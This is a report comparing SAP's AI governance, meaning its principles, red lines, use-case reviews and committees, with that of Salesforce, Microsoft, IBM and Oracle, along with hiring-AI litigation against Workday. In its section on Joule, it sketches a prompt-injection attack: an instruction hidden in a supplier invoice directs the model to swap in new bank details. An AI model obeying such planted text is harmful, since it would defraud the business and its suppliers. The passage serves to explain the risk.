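# SAP's responsible AI governance compared with other enterprise software vendors

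## What rules has SAP set for its AI, and how does it apply them?

SAP, based in Walldorf, Germany, makes enterprise software, the programs other organisations use to manage their finances, staff, purchasing, sales and supply chains. Its cloud business brought in €21.02 billion in 2025, according to a summary of the *SAP SE 2025 Integrated Report*. SAP has had written principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and an ethics committee since 2018. It now assesses every specific application of AI, or "use case", before release. Companies usually call such arrangements "responsible AI" or "AI governance".

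Much of SAP's AI reaches users through Joule, an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks inside SAP's programs. SAP's *Letter from the CEO* reports that Joule had 1,300 skills by the end of 2024, covering 80 percent of its users' most common tasks, and that SAP had delivered more than 130 AI use cases to customers. Because customers keep their personnel files, payrolls and supplier records in SAP's software, AI inside it tends to affect hiring, pay and purchasing. In 2025, SAP also bought SmartRecruiters, which makes recruiting software. The people a mistake would hurt, such as rejected applicants, often never chose to deal with SAP.

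### From seven principles to version 3.0

SAP published its first Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in September 2018. In the seven principles, SAP said it would follow its values, design for people, enable "business beyond bias", strive for transparency and integrity, uphold quality and safety standards, put data protection and privacy at the core of its work, and engage with the wider societal challenges of AI. The principles were more a statement of intent than a set of rules. An AI Ethics Steering Committee would advise product teams, and SAP promised to try to prevent uses that conflicted with the principles.

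SAP (2022) set rules for its AI in the Global AI Ethics Policy, version 1.0, which took effect on 1 January 2022. SAP's training material describes the policy as the company's binding standard for all employees. The policy kept the seven principles and added requirements for developing, deploying, using and selling AI. For instance, a human must set the system's goal, and a chatbot must make clear to users that it is a machine. Phrases such as "shall endeavor" and "wherever possible" softened many of the requirements. SAP said it wrote the policy because AI had moved into common use faster than governments had issued guidance on it.

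SAP told Technology Magazine (2025) that in September 2024 it rebuilt the policy on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states of the UN agency UNESCO had adopted in 2021. Ten principles replaced the earlier seven. In its account of the change, SAP assigned the first seven new principles to the teams that build AI. The first, "proportionality and do no harm", limits a system to what its purpose requires. Under the next six, AI should be safe and secure, treat people fairly, be sustainable, protect personal data, stay under human control and work in a way that users can understand. The last three apply to those who govern AI, who must make sure that people answer for what a system does, spread knowledge about AI, and work with outside groups on rules that adapt as the technology changes.

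Version 3.0 followed on 15 June 2026. SAP (2026) kept the ten principles but shortened the name of the first to "Proportionality", though it still asks developers, in the text beneath that name, to minimise potential harm. SAP also drew on more outside frameworks, including the EU AI Act. The Act also works largely by use case, banning some uses and attaching duties to others based on their risk (slides from SAPinsider, 2024).

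The larger change was in scope. Version 1.0 covered AI that SAP had developed, including any third-party components it contained. Version 3.0 also covers suppliers' AI that SAP resells or uses internally, and it requires endorsed partners to put their products through SAP's ethics assessment. Customers remain solely responsible for using the systems lawfully and for their intended purpose.

### How the red lines changed

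A red line is a purpose for which nobody at SAP may develop, deploy, sell or use AI. In 2022 these prohibitions were scattered through the policy's passages on bias and society. The *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz, Welsch and Wieczorek, 2023), a guide for SAP's developers, gathered them under one heading and sorted them into three categories: personal freedom, society and environment.

The wording on surveillance has changed most. In version 1.0, SAP prohibited surveillance that targets individuals or groups "with the purpose of disregarding or abusing" their human rights. Read literally, this did not rule out targeting people for other purposes, and it required reviewers to judge the intentions of whoever wanted the system. In version 3.0, SAP forbids using surveillance to target individuals or groups for any purpose, and names emotion recognition alongside facial recognition.

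| Subject | SAP's version 1.0, January 2022 | SAP's version 3.0, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Ban on targeting people, if the purpose is to disregard or abuse their human rights | Ban on targeting people, with no such condition |
| Deception and manipulation | Ban on use through public forums, media and the like | Ban wherever deception or unfair manipulation is the goal |
| Debate and elections | Ban on undermining human debate or democratic electoral systems | Ban on undermining public debates or electoral systems or processes |
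| Social scoring | No separate rule | Ban on morally assessing or classifying people's social behaviour |
| Environment | "Minimum to no explicit damage" | No red line; sustainability remains one of the ten principles |

Both versions ban discrimination and the re-identification of people in anonymised data. The ban on social scoring is older than version 3.0, since SAP already listed it in a training course that was online in May 2026.

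SAP's red lines no longer have a separate category for environmental harm. The 2023 handbook included one, and in 2024 SAP still prohibited AI that causes "intentional damage to the environment". Version 3.0 has only two categories, personal freedom and society. A system that wastes energy can still conflict with the sustainability principle, but that calls for weighing the issue and taking measures rather than ending the project, as a red line would require.

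Several of the current bans still depend on intent, covering systems "designed to" have harmful impacts or built "with the goal of" deceiving people. They therefore mostly do not cover unintended harm, which the review is meant to catch.

### The review, step by step

Under the 2022 policy, an employee who suspected that a use case might breach the rules raised the concern first within their own unit. If the unit could not settle the matter, the employee e-mailed the AI Ethics Office, a small coordinating body under the Chief Sustainability Officer, and the office convened the Steering Committee. If the committee could not reach a decision, it could pass the case to the Sustainability Council, SAP's highest sustainability body, for final arbitration. Cases with consequences for the whole company could go on to the Executive Board. The policy also mentioned an impact assessment list for sorting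 use cases, but the procedure in its governance chapter depended on someone noticing and reporting a problem.

The *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2026) now requires every use case to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, whether or not anyone is worried about it. The product team supplies much of the information. SAP's *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement* describes declarations in which teams explain how their use case complies with the policy, so the quality of the review depends partly on how candidly and how well a team describes its own product.

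The red-line check comes next. If the use case matches a prohibited purpose, version 3.0 forbids any further development, deployment, sale or use.

A use case that passes may still be high-risk, which in SAP's process means that it is permitted but needs an additional assessment. (The EU AI Act uses the same words for a separate legal category.) In the list that SAP published in 2024, any one of five criteria was enough:

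- the use case processes personal data;
- it processes sensitive personal data;
- it could harm the well-being of individuals or groups, including their finances;
- it makes automated decisions;
- it belongs to a high-risk sector, such as human resources, healthcare or law enforcement.

The 2023 handbook added that fully anonymised data did not count as personal data, and that systems which only make recommendations did not count as automated decision-making.

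The next step for a high-risk case has changed over the years. In 2023, every such case had to go before the Steering Committee. In 2024, SAP's ethics organisation first checked whether the classification was right, and the committee then reviewed the confirmed cases. Medert (October 2026) wrote in *Your AI Advantage Will Come From Governance, Not Performance* that the AI Ethics Office helps teams put safeguards in place and that some cases "may be escalated" to the committee. The training course from the same year is ambiguous. In it, SAP describes the committee as the body that approves high-risk use cases, but says a few lines later that such cases may be escalated or stopped. The course lists the Executive Board as overseer of the whole strategy and does not mention the Sustainability Council.

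If reviewers find no ethically acceptable trade-off, an SAP project cannot go ahead in its original form, though the team can still propose a different design. The wording of this rule has stayed almost the same since 2022.

Employees can raise doubts with their managers and then with the AI Ethics Office. People outside the company can report concerns anonymously through a tool named SpeakOut.

### A worked example: ranking job applicants

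Suppose a team in SAP's human resources business wants to build a feature that ranks job applicants by how well they fit a vacancy. This example is close to those in SAP's 2023 handbook, which follows a team from SuccessFactors, SAP's human resources suite, through the stages of development and cites a discriminatory recruiting tool at Amazon as the kind of failure behind the high-risk criteria.

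The team fills in its assessment before it builds a prototype. It has to define the system's purpose and how much the system may decide without a person. For a feature that handles applicants, the most important thing to settle at this point is whether it only sorts them or can also reject them.

The next check is against the red lines. A ranking by qualifications and experience crosses none of them, but some variants might. Scoring candidates on their social media behaviour comes close to the ban on social scoring, and reading their facial expressions in video interviews would at least raise a question under the surveillance rule. Discrimination is harder to place because version 3.0 forbids AI *for* discrimination. A ranking intended to keep out older applicants therefore fails, but one that unintentionally picked up the same bias from past hiring decisions would probably pass this check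 and reach the reviewers as a fairness problem.

The feature is clearly high-risk under the 2024 criteria because a CV is personal data and human resources is a listed sector. It is less clear whether the feature also involves automated decision-making. The handbook makes an exception for recommendations, so a ranked list that a recruiter may ignore would not count, but a rule that rejected everyone below fiftieth place would. The feature is high-risk either way, since meeting one criterion is enough, but the distinction matters when reviewers later decide how much human control to require.

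In the additional assessment, the AI Ethics Office would look at safeguards. Lombana Diaz and colleagues asked for balanced and representative data, measures to detect unfair bias, and a person who can always overrule the system. They also wanted developers to involve the people affected wherever possible, which here would mean applicants as well as recruiters. For systems that profile people, the 2022 policy also required that anyone who asked receive reasons detailed enough to challenge the decision. If doubts remained, the case could go to the Steering Committee, which might approve the feature, ask for changes or stop it.

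After release, the recruiter would see a notice on screen. SAP requires a short notice for every AI feature and a more detailed acknowledgement for complex or high-risk ones. In its training course, SAP also calls for continued monitoring and re-evaluation once a system is running.

### Who decides and who advises

The Steering Committee consists entirely of SAP managers. SAP listed twelve members in August 2026. Three of them design, build or sell the products: Walter Sun, the global head of AI; Arin Bhowmick, the chief design officer; and Jan Bungert, the Chief Revenue Officer for SAP Business AI. Four run functions that check the rest of the company: data protection, audit and risk, legal affairs, and quality management. The other five head government affairs, corporate strategy, sustainability, the customer data office, and inclusion and social impact. Rashmi Verma, who heads inclusion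 and social impact, was added after March, when SAP listed eleven members.

Bungert has a conflict of interest on the committee, because his job is to bring in revenue from the products whose use cases it reviews. There is a case for including him, since a sales organisation that took part in a decision may be less inclined to work around it. But SAP does not explain on its page about the committee how members vote or whether they step aside when their own products come up.

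SAP gets outside advice on AI ethics from its Advisory Panel, a group of experts. TDWI's *SAP Creates Ethics Advisory Panel for AI* (2018) reported the first five appointments, which included the theologian Peter Dabrock; Susan Liautaud, who teaches public policy and law at Stanford; Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech; and Henning Kagermann. TDWI listed Kagermann as chairman of the board of trustees at acatech, Germany's academy of engineering sciences, but he had also been SAP's chief executive until 2009, so not every member was an outsider.

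For the panel's 2023 meeting, SAP (2023) again listed Dabrock and Liautaud, but not Kagermann. It also listed Nicholas Wright, a consultant and scholar affiliated with Georgetown University; Paul Twomey, a founding figure of the internet body ICANN; and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria. SAP's current page mentions the panel but none of its members.

The panel meets twice a year and passes its findings to the Steering Committee and the Executive Board. SAP describes the panel's role as discussion and feedback, and doesn't mention any power to block a product. The panel may still have real influence. Ruttkamp-Bloem had chaired the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation, and SAP adopted it as the basis of its policy a year after the meeting. In an interview, she said that SAP, unlike other companies she had consulted, would pause a project over ethical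 concerns. She is better placed than most to know, but the interview appeared on SAP's own news site and she gave no example of a paused project.

### What the 2025 figures show

In 2025 SAP assessed 860 AI use cases and classed 44 percent, about 378, as high-risk. Medert, SAP's head of sustainability and a member of the Steering Committee, gives these figures, citing the company's Integrated Report for 2025. They cannot be compared directly with the roughly 130 use cases SAP had released by the end of 2024, because SAP assesses use cases early in development and its policy also covers AI for internal use.

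The figures show that the review is more than a formality. They also suggest why the Steering Committee may no longer see every high-risk case. To review all 378, its members would have had to handle more than seven a week on top of their ordinary jobs.

In 2023, SAP regarded *all* generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, as high-risk. It cited invented answers, biased output, possible misuse and unsettled copyright law, and that year's handbook included a question about generative AI in its decision flowchart. SAP had probably dropped this rule by 2025, since generative AI is not among the five criteria of 2024. If the rule had still applied in 2025, none of the 482 or so cases outside the high-risk class would have been generative AI, which is possible but would be surprising for a company building so much around Joule. Medert does not break the total down by type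 of AI.

He also does not say how many use cases the reviewers rejected, delayed or sent back for redesign. That number would be more useful for understanding the process than the 860. A high-risk share of 44 percent is equally consistent with a review that often forces changes and one that adds paperwork but approves nearly everything.

### What the ISO certificate covers

There is some outside checking. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its AI. An external auditor checks whether the organisation has such a system and follows it, and if so certifies it for a stated scope. Certification is therefore evidence that the review process exists and runs, but it does not show that any given product treats people fairly, and a certified company could still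 ship a biased applicant ranking.

SAP holds the certification for Joule, SAP AI Core (a service for running AI models) and "key" Business AI products that it does not list on its page. In March 2026 SAP announced certification "for AI governance and provisioning", but by August the heading on the page read "for ethical AI governance". The word "ethical" is SAP's own description of its system, not a status granted under the standard.

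## How do Salesforce, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle govern their AI?

Other enterprise software vendors also sell AI that works inside their customers' records, and they see only part of what customers do with it. Oracle's business applications compete directly with SAP's. Salesforce makes software for sales and customer service, and its Agentforce product lets customers set up AI agents that answer enquiries or write to potential buyers. Microsoft sells business applications, the Copilot assistant and the Azure cloud service, on which other organisations run their own software. IBM sells software and consulting. All four have a process for reviewing AI, but they differ in which projects they review closely and what they forbid customers to do.

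### What starts a review

Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) describes a review that starts with a form. Product teams answer questions designed to identify risks, and the score determines which products get a full review. In that review, product managers from the company's Office of Ethical and Humane Use list the ways the product could do harm and rate each risk with and without the proposed safeguards. Problems go into the system that engineers use for software bugs, with an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved problem can delay or block a launch. Tracking ethical problems alongside bugs makes them harder for engineers to overlook than if they were recorded in a committee's minutes.

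One published Salesforce case concerns an agent that writes sales e-mails. Reviewers saw a risk that messages would go out before any manager had read them, so by default the system sends them in batches after a delay. Salesforce admitted that this was only a partial solution, because each message was stored in its recipient's record and managers had no good overall view. Dashboards to fix that were still in development.

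Microsoft's internal rulebook for AI is its Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company rebuilt the Standard over the past year. One chapter now covers AI that Microsoft develops, and another covers AI applications it deploys from other companies. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and an automated system directs them to the requirements that apply. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in this way before release.

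Microsoft gives closer attention to "Sensitive Uses". A case qualifies if its foreseeable use *or misuse* could lead to any of the following:

- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as a system that prioritises access to healthcare;
- significant physical or psychological injury;
- a restriction of human rights, such as cameras in public places that discourage people from assembling.

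The company's Office of Responsible AI received more than 450 such cases in the same twelve months, out of more than 1,900 since 2019. That is nearly double the average of roughly 240 a year in the earlier years. More than 30 percent of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomy. Nearly 30 percent were systems built for a particular customer, so reviewers can at least know who will use them.

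SAP's 2024 criteria are broader than Microsoft's because they class any use case that processes personal data as high-risk, while Microsoft's depend on what could happen to a person. SAP classed about 378 use cases as high-risk in 2025, not far short of Microsoft's total, although Microsoft is a much larger company. Microsoft's narrower test keeps many routine cases out of review, but it relies more on reviewers' ability to foresee misuse.

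IBM relies on designated employees, known as focal points, in its business units. According to IBM's (2024) account of its AI Ethics Board's first five years, a focal point looks at the data behind a proposed system, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for harm. The focal point deals with the risks of individual projects and forwards them to the board "as necessary". IBM gives no threshold for forwarding in that account, so much depends on the judgement of people who work in the unit that wants the product.

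Oracle also has a compulsory review. *Turning ISO/IEC 42001 Principles into Practice in Oracle AI Agent Studio*, by Oracle employees Faini and Nasrany (2026), describes the Oracle AI Review as a "mandatory gate" for every AI product that customers or the public will use. It includes a formal assessment of possible effects on privacy, safety, discrimination and fundamental rights, with extra questions for higher-risk products. Security reviewers and those who approve third-party software must also consent before release. The description does not extend to AI that Oracle uses only internally, whereas SAP's policy covers internal use too.

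### Who decides, and who only advises

Like SAP, the other companies leave decisions about AI to their own managers. Salesforce has an AI Trust Council of executives from security, engineering, product, legal, the ethics office and other departments. It meets every two weeks, and Salesforce says it exists partly to speed up decisions on AI products. The head of the ethics office reports to a board committee every quarter.

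Salesforce involves outsiders through its Ethical Use Advisory Council, founded in 2018. Its members include academics and people from civil society groups, as well as Salesforce executives and frontline employees. The council meets quarterly, twice as often as SAP's Advisory Panel, and guides the ethics office's recommendations to leadership. Salesforce describes the council's work as guidance and feedback, much as SAP describes its panel's, and does not mention a veto.

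Microsoft's Responsible AI Council has more senior leadership than SAP's Steering Committee. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, and its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including sales. The council holds quarterly oversight meetings, while the Office of Responsible AI works on individual cases with the product and customer teams.

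Microsoft brings in outsiders mainly as testers. Over the past year, it worked with ten firms that test AI systems for general risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. These testers can show that a system is unsafe, but Microsoft describes no role for them in judging whether a particular customer should have a system that works as intended.

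IBM has since renamed its AI Ethics Board the Responsible Technology Board, and the board's remit now includes quantum computing. IBM lists Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi as co-chairs. Rossi was also co-chair in 2024, alongside Christina Montgomery, then chief privacy and trust officer. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, ranks above the board. IBM says the committee helps set the company's risk tolerance.

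All eight board members whom IBM quoted in 2024 worked for the company. One of them, Ritika Gunnar, managed its data and AI software products, so IBM's board had the same kind of conflict of interest as SAP's committee. IBM also works with outside bodies, including a technology ethics laboratory at the University of Notre Dame, but it describes that work as research and training, not as part of deciding cases.

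Oracle has published the least about who approves its AI products. Faini and Nasrany do not name the people or body that approves a product in the Oracle AI Review, so customers cannot tell from their account whether sales managers have a say. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging whether the review is strong or weak.

Oracle describes its controls to customers in its *Artificial Intelligence Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ)* (2026), a standard form for cloud companies. It says that an internal audit team reviews compliance with its policies, including those on AI, and that executives and the board of directors see the findings, which are otherwise confidential. An outside auditor, Schellman, has certified several of Oracle's AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Oracle names the services covered, which include its Fusion business applications, NetSuite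 and its cloud AI services, and its list is fuller than the one SAP gives for its own certificate.

### What customers may not do

SAP's red lines apply to its own conduct, but Salesforce goes further by writing a list of bans into its customer contracts. Any violation of its Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy (5 August 2025 version) is a material breach of the customer's agreement.

Salesforce's most important rule for hiring covers automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". Customers may use Salesforce's AI in such decisions only if a human makes the final decision and considers more than the system's recommendation. The people affected must also be able to learn what part the AI played and the main reasons for the result. For payday lending, Salesforce bans automated decision-making even when a human makes the final decision.

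Several of the other bans resemble the EU AI Act's prohibited practices. They cover harmful social scoring, predicting crime solely from someone's personality or profile, and reading emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. Because these bans are contract terms, they also apply to customers in countries with no such law. Salesforce adds some bans of its own, including one on using generative AI to create political campaign material for the public. Their weakness is enforcement, because Salesforce has to find out about a violation before it can act.

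Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes three groups of uses. "Restricted" uses have specific limits, which the Office of Responsible AI defines and updates. "Sensitive" uses go to that office for review. "Unsupported" uses are those for which Microsoft did not design or test a system, or which it recommends that customers avoid. A recommendation is much weaker than a contractual ban, though Microsoft's terms of service do ban some uses, including the mass surveillance of civilians.

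IBM's page about responsible technology sets out principles such as transparency and fairness but does not list any uses forbidden to customers. IBM's contracts may well contain such limits.

Oracle says it does not deploy AI systems that the law prohibits, such as those banned by the EU AI Act. Faini and Nasrany give the example of certain uses of facial recognition and biometric data, which Oracle's policy prohibits in regions that do not allow them, such as the European Union. On that description, Oracle could sell a system in one country and refuse to sell it in another. A company that follows only the law also has little to guide it where legislators have not yet acted.

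All four companies would probably allow the applicant-ranking feature in some form. Salesforce would let a customer use it if a recruiter made the final decision and considered more than the ranking, and if applicants could get an explanation. The customer therefore could not automatically reject everyone ranked below fiftieth. Microsoft would send it to a Sensitive Uses review, because getting a job is a life opportunity. At IBM, a focal point would assess it and could forward it to the board, but no published rule determines the outcome. Oracle would put it through its mandatory review, probably with the extended questions, and leave the customer responsible for human oversight of the hiring decision.

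### Four tests in practice

In the best-known disputes over where these companies' technology may be used, top executives made the key decisions, and no ethics body is known to have played a decisive part.

At Salesforce, the dispute is over immigration enforcement. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that chief executive Marc Benioff had communicated with US officials about using AI to speed up hiring for mass deportations, as KTVU's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE* recounts. Documents showed that Salesforce had offered to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hire 10,000 new agents quickly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch*. Benzinga quoted a protest letter to the company that said Salesforce had also proposed using AI to vet reports to the agency's tip line.

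Little of this clearly conflicts with Salesforce's policy for customers. Sorting job applications for ICE is much the same task as the applicant-ranking feature performs, and the policy allows it if a person makes the decision. Vetting tips would break the rule on predicting crime only if the system relied solely on profiling. The letter nevertheless called the use of Agentforce for this work a "fundamental betrayal" of the commitment to ethical technology. It objected to the customer and its purpose. Most of Salesforce's AI rules, like SAP's red lines, concern particular uses, so a company can follow such rules and still sell to an agency whose work its staff find abhorrent.

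Salesforce had faced a similar protest in 2018, when employees asked it to reconsider a contract with US Customs and Border Protection. Benioff replied that the agency was not using Salesforce's software to separate migrant families, and the company kept the contract. Salesforce set up its ethics office after that protest, but whether the office had any part in the 2025 offer is not publicly known. The objections have continued. Madrid-Lilly (2026), in *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action*, reported that students of the Zen master Thích Nhất Hạnh, who influenced Benioff, had delivered a letter asking him to end the company's contracts with ICE.

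Salesforce also decided in 2017 not to develop facial recognition, citing concerns about accuracy, bias and privacy. It did not yet have an ethics office, but it consulted customers, privacy advocates and policymakers before deciding.

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to an existing customer, a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, but after the August report it opened a new review with an outside law firm. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and that it did not provide technology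 for the mass surveillance of civilians.

Smith also said that Microsoft's privacy commitments had kept it from looking at the customer's data, and he thanked the Guardian for information the company could not have obtained itself. A review before release could not have caught this, since storing files is an ordinary use of a cloud service. Smith co-leads the Responsible AI Council, but he based the decision on the terms of service, and neither the council nor the Office of Responsible AI is known to have taken part.

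In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the US Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM's ethics board already existed, but Krishna did not mention it in the letter, and IBM's account of the board's first five years does not mention the decision. In 2023 the Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had agreed to build a biometric system for the British government that would include face matching. IBM replied that the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance.

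The evidence on Oracle is harder to interpret. The Intercept reported in 2021, based on company presentations, that Oracle had marketed its data-analysis software to police in China. Oracle disputed the report and described the slides as ideas for new business. No ethics body is known to have made a decision in the case, which predates ISO/IEC 42001, the standard Oracle models its current review on.

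### What the companies report about results

Microsoft publishes the most figures, but it breaks its Sensitive Uses cases down by technology and type of customer, not by outcome. In 2023 it said in general terms that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Salesforce gives no totals in its account of the review process, but its description of the e-mail agent is more informative than a total would be because it includes a problem the company had not solved.

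IBM reported that more than 600 suppliers had been trained in technology ethics by the end of 2023, and its public catalogue lists more than 60 risks. It did not say how many proposals its board had reviewed or refused. Oracle keeps its internal audit findings confidential and may well stop projects without announcing it. Based on its published totals, SAP is closer in openness to Microsoft than to IBM or Oracle.

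| | SAP | Salesforce | Microsoft | IBM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts a review** | Every use case; extra assessment if high-risk | Product team's request; score sets priority | Release of generative AI; three triggers for Sensitive Uses | Focal point's assessment in the business unit | Every AI product for customers or the public |
| **Who decides** | Ethics office and Steering Committee of managers | Ethics office's reviewers and AI Trust Council of executives | Office of Responsible AI reviews; council of executives oversees | Focal points and Responsible Technology Board | Body not named |
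| **Part played by outsiders** | Advisory Panel gives advice | Experts on advisory council give advice | Firms and government institutes test systems | Research partners; no known part in cases | Auditor certifies the management system |
| **Limits on customers** | Lawful and intended use; SAP will not sell for red-line purposes | Detailed bans in the contract | Restricted uses; ban on mass surveillance of civilians | No list on its responsible technology page | Practices banned by local law |
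| **Published results** | 860 cases in 2025, 44 percent high-risk | Case studies | More than 450 Sensitive Uses cases in a year; case studies | No case numbers in its five-year account | Audit findings confidential |

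## Does narrow business AI avoid the risks of frontier models?

SAP built its review around narrow business AI, which performs a defined business task such as matching invoices to payments. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable currently available, and their developers test them for far more extreme dangers. Companies like SAP would have a good argument for lighter rules if narrow products could not pose such dangers. That argument holds for some of SAP's products but is weakest for the agents SAP now promotes most.

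### The case for lighter rules

An invoice-matching feature receives an invoice and a list of payments and proposes a match. It works on one company's data with the permissions of the clerk using it, so it can't open the payroll unless the clerk can. It keeps a log, and the clerk approves each match before the books change. Nobody could use the feature to plan a cyberattack. A mistake may cost the company money, but its accountants can usually trace and correct it.

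SAP's policy relies on limiting what its AI products do. In version 3.0, SAP (2026) says a finished product's behaviour should match the purpose and tasks its developers defined. It also requires developers to build in logging and watch for drift, a gradual change in how the system performs.

A use-case review looks for harms that arise from the task, such as a biased ranking, a leak of personal data or a wrong decision about someone's pay. Frontier safety frameworks start from what a model can do, regardless of its intended use. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research unaided. Microsoft rates the risk from each capability on a scale from low to critical. A high or critical rating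 calls for stronger security and safeguards, and Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

Tests for weapons risks and tests for bias cannot replace each other. Microsoft's weapons testers would find nothing dangerous in an invoice-matching tool. A model could also pass every test in the company's framework and still rank women below equally qualified men.

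### A narrow tool in court: Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over AI in hiring concerns a narrow tool made by Workday, which competes with SAP in personnel and finance software. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in a job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It does much the same job as the applicant ranking that SAP would class as high-risk.

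Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. He claims that Workday's screening tools disadvantage Black, older and disabled applicants. His main legal theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally.

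Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was not covered by the anti-discrimination laws. In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had delegated part of their hiring to its software. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had also argued that Workday could be liable, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Lin rejected the plaintiff's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and found that he had not plausibly alleged intentional discrimination.

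In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action in May for applicants aged forty and over, which allowed others to join the age claim. Workday had argued that it did not recommend applicants. Lin answered that a person with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software could not reject anyone by itself. Workday therefore remained in the case even where a human made the final decision.

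Workday had two more setbacks in court in the summer of 2026. Judge Lin allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal on the age claims.

On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject the wider race, sex, age and disability classes the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If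 that comparison holds up, the plaintiffs will find it hard to show that the AI caused the rejections. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Even so, the case shows how many people a narrow tool can affect. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. According to court filings cited by Sellers, about 1.1 billion applications have been rejected through it, though nobody has established how many of those the AI had scored. A bias in shared software could harm the same person at one employer after another, whereas a prejudiced recruiter harms only one employer's applicants.

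The case also shows that outsiders may learn little from a vendor's own checks. Workday says it rigorously tests its products under its Responsible AI programme. But the plaintiffs asked for its bias-testing data, and in June a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected it, according to Law360's case digest, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Applicants therefore cannot find out whether the data shows that Workday's tools are fair.

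### The general models behind Joule

Joule is a business product, but it depends on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can produce text on almost any subject. Other companies train most of these models. SAP offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, among others, through its generative AI hub. SAP says that when a product uses a model hosted by another company, the customer's data goes to that company only for processing, and the company does not keep it.

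The models that Joule itself uses in late 2026 are harder to identify. In October, SAP (2026) said that customers could choose from more than 70 models in Joule Studio, its tool for building agents, but it named none of them. Joule Work, the new interface to SAP's assistants, also connects to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but that does not show that Anthropic's models run Joule. A customer who wants to know whether a frontier model processes its personnel files would have to ask SAP.

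Joule probably adds little to the risk that someone will get help with a biological weapon. An employee seeking such help has easier routes than a purchasing assistant, and the model's developer should already have tested for the danger. Cyberattack and loss of control deserve more attention, because SAP's products give a model access to business records and the ability to change them. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice telling the model to replace the supplier's bank details. A general model may follow the instruction because it receives the invoice and the user's request as the same kind of text.

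The narrow-AI argument works much better for another SAP model, SAP-RPT, which works on tables. Given rows in which the outcome is known, it predicts the missing value in a new row, such as whether a customer will pay late. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that the latest version, SAP-RPT-2.0, will also detect anomalies and work across several linked tables. The model does not hold conversations or write code, so most tests for frontier models would be pointless for it.

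Narrow business models can still cause ordinary harms. If a company's past promotions favoured men, a model that predicts promotions from those records may favour them too. The stakes also depend on where customers use the model. SAP and the hardware maker HPE plan to run SAP-RPT-2.0 on the International Space Station in 2027 to predict faults and fill in missing sensor readings. That task is narrow, but a missed fault there could be much more serious than a late payment.

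### When agents combine approved functions

An AI agent carries out several steps, including changes in other software, to reach a goal. In October SAP announced 40 assistants and 300 agents, some of them from partners (MacDonald, 2026, *SAP TechEd in 2026*). Each agent can receive requests from other agents. SAP began offering Joule Work to all customers in the same month, and its chief executive, Christian Klein, spoke of more than 400 million SAP users (Taylor, 2026, *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action*).

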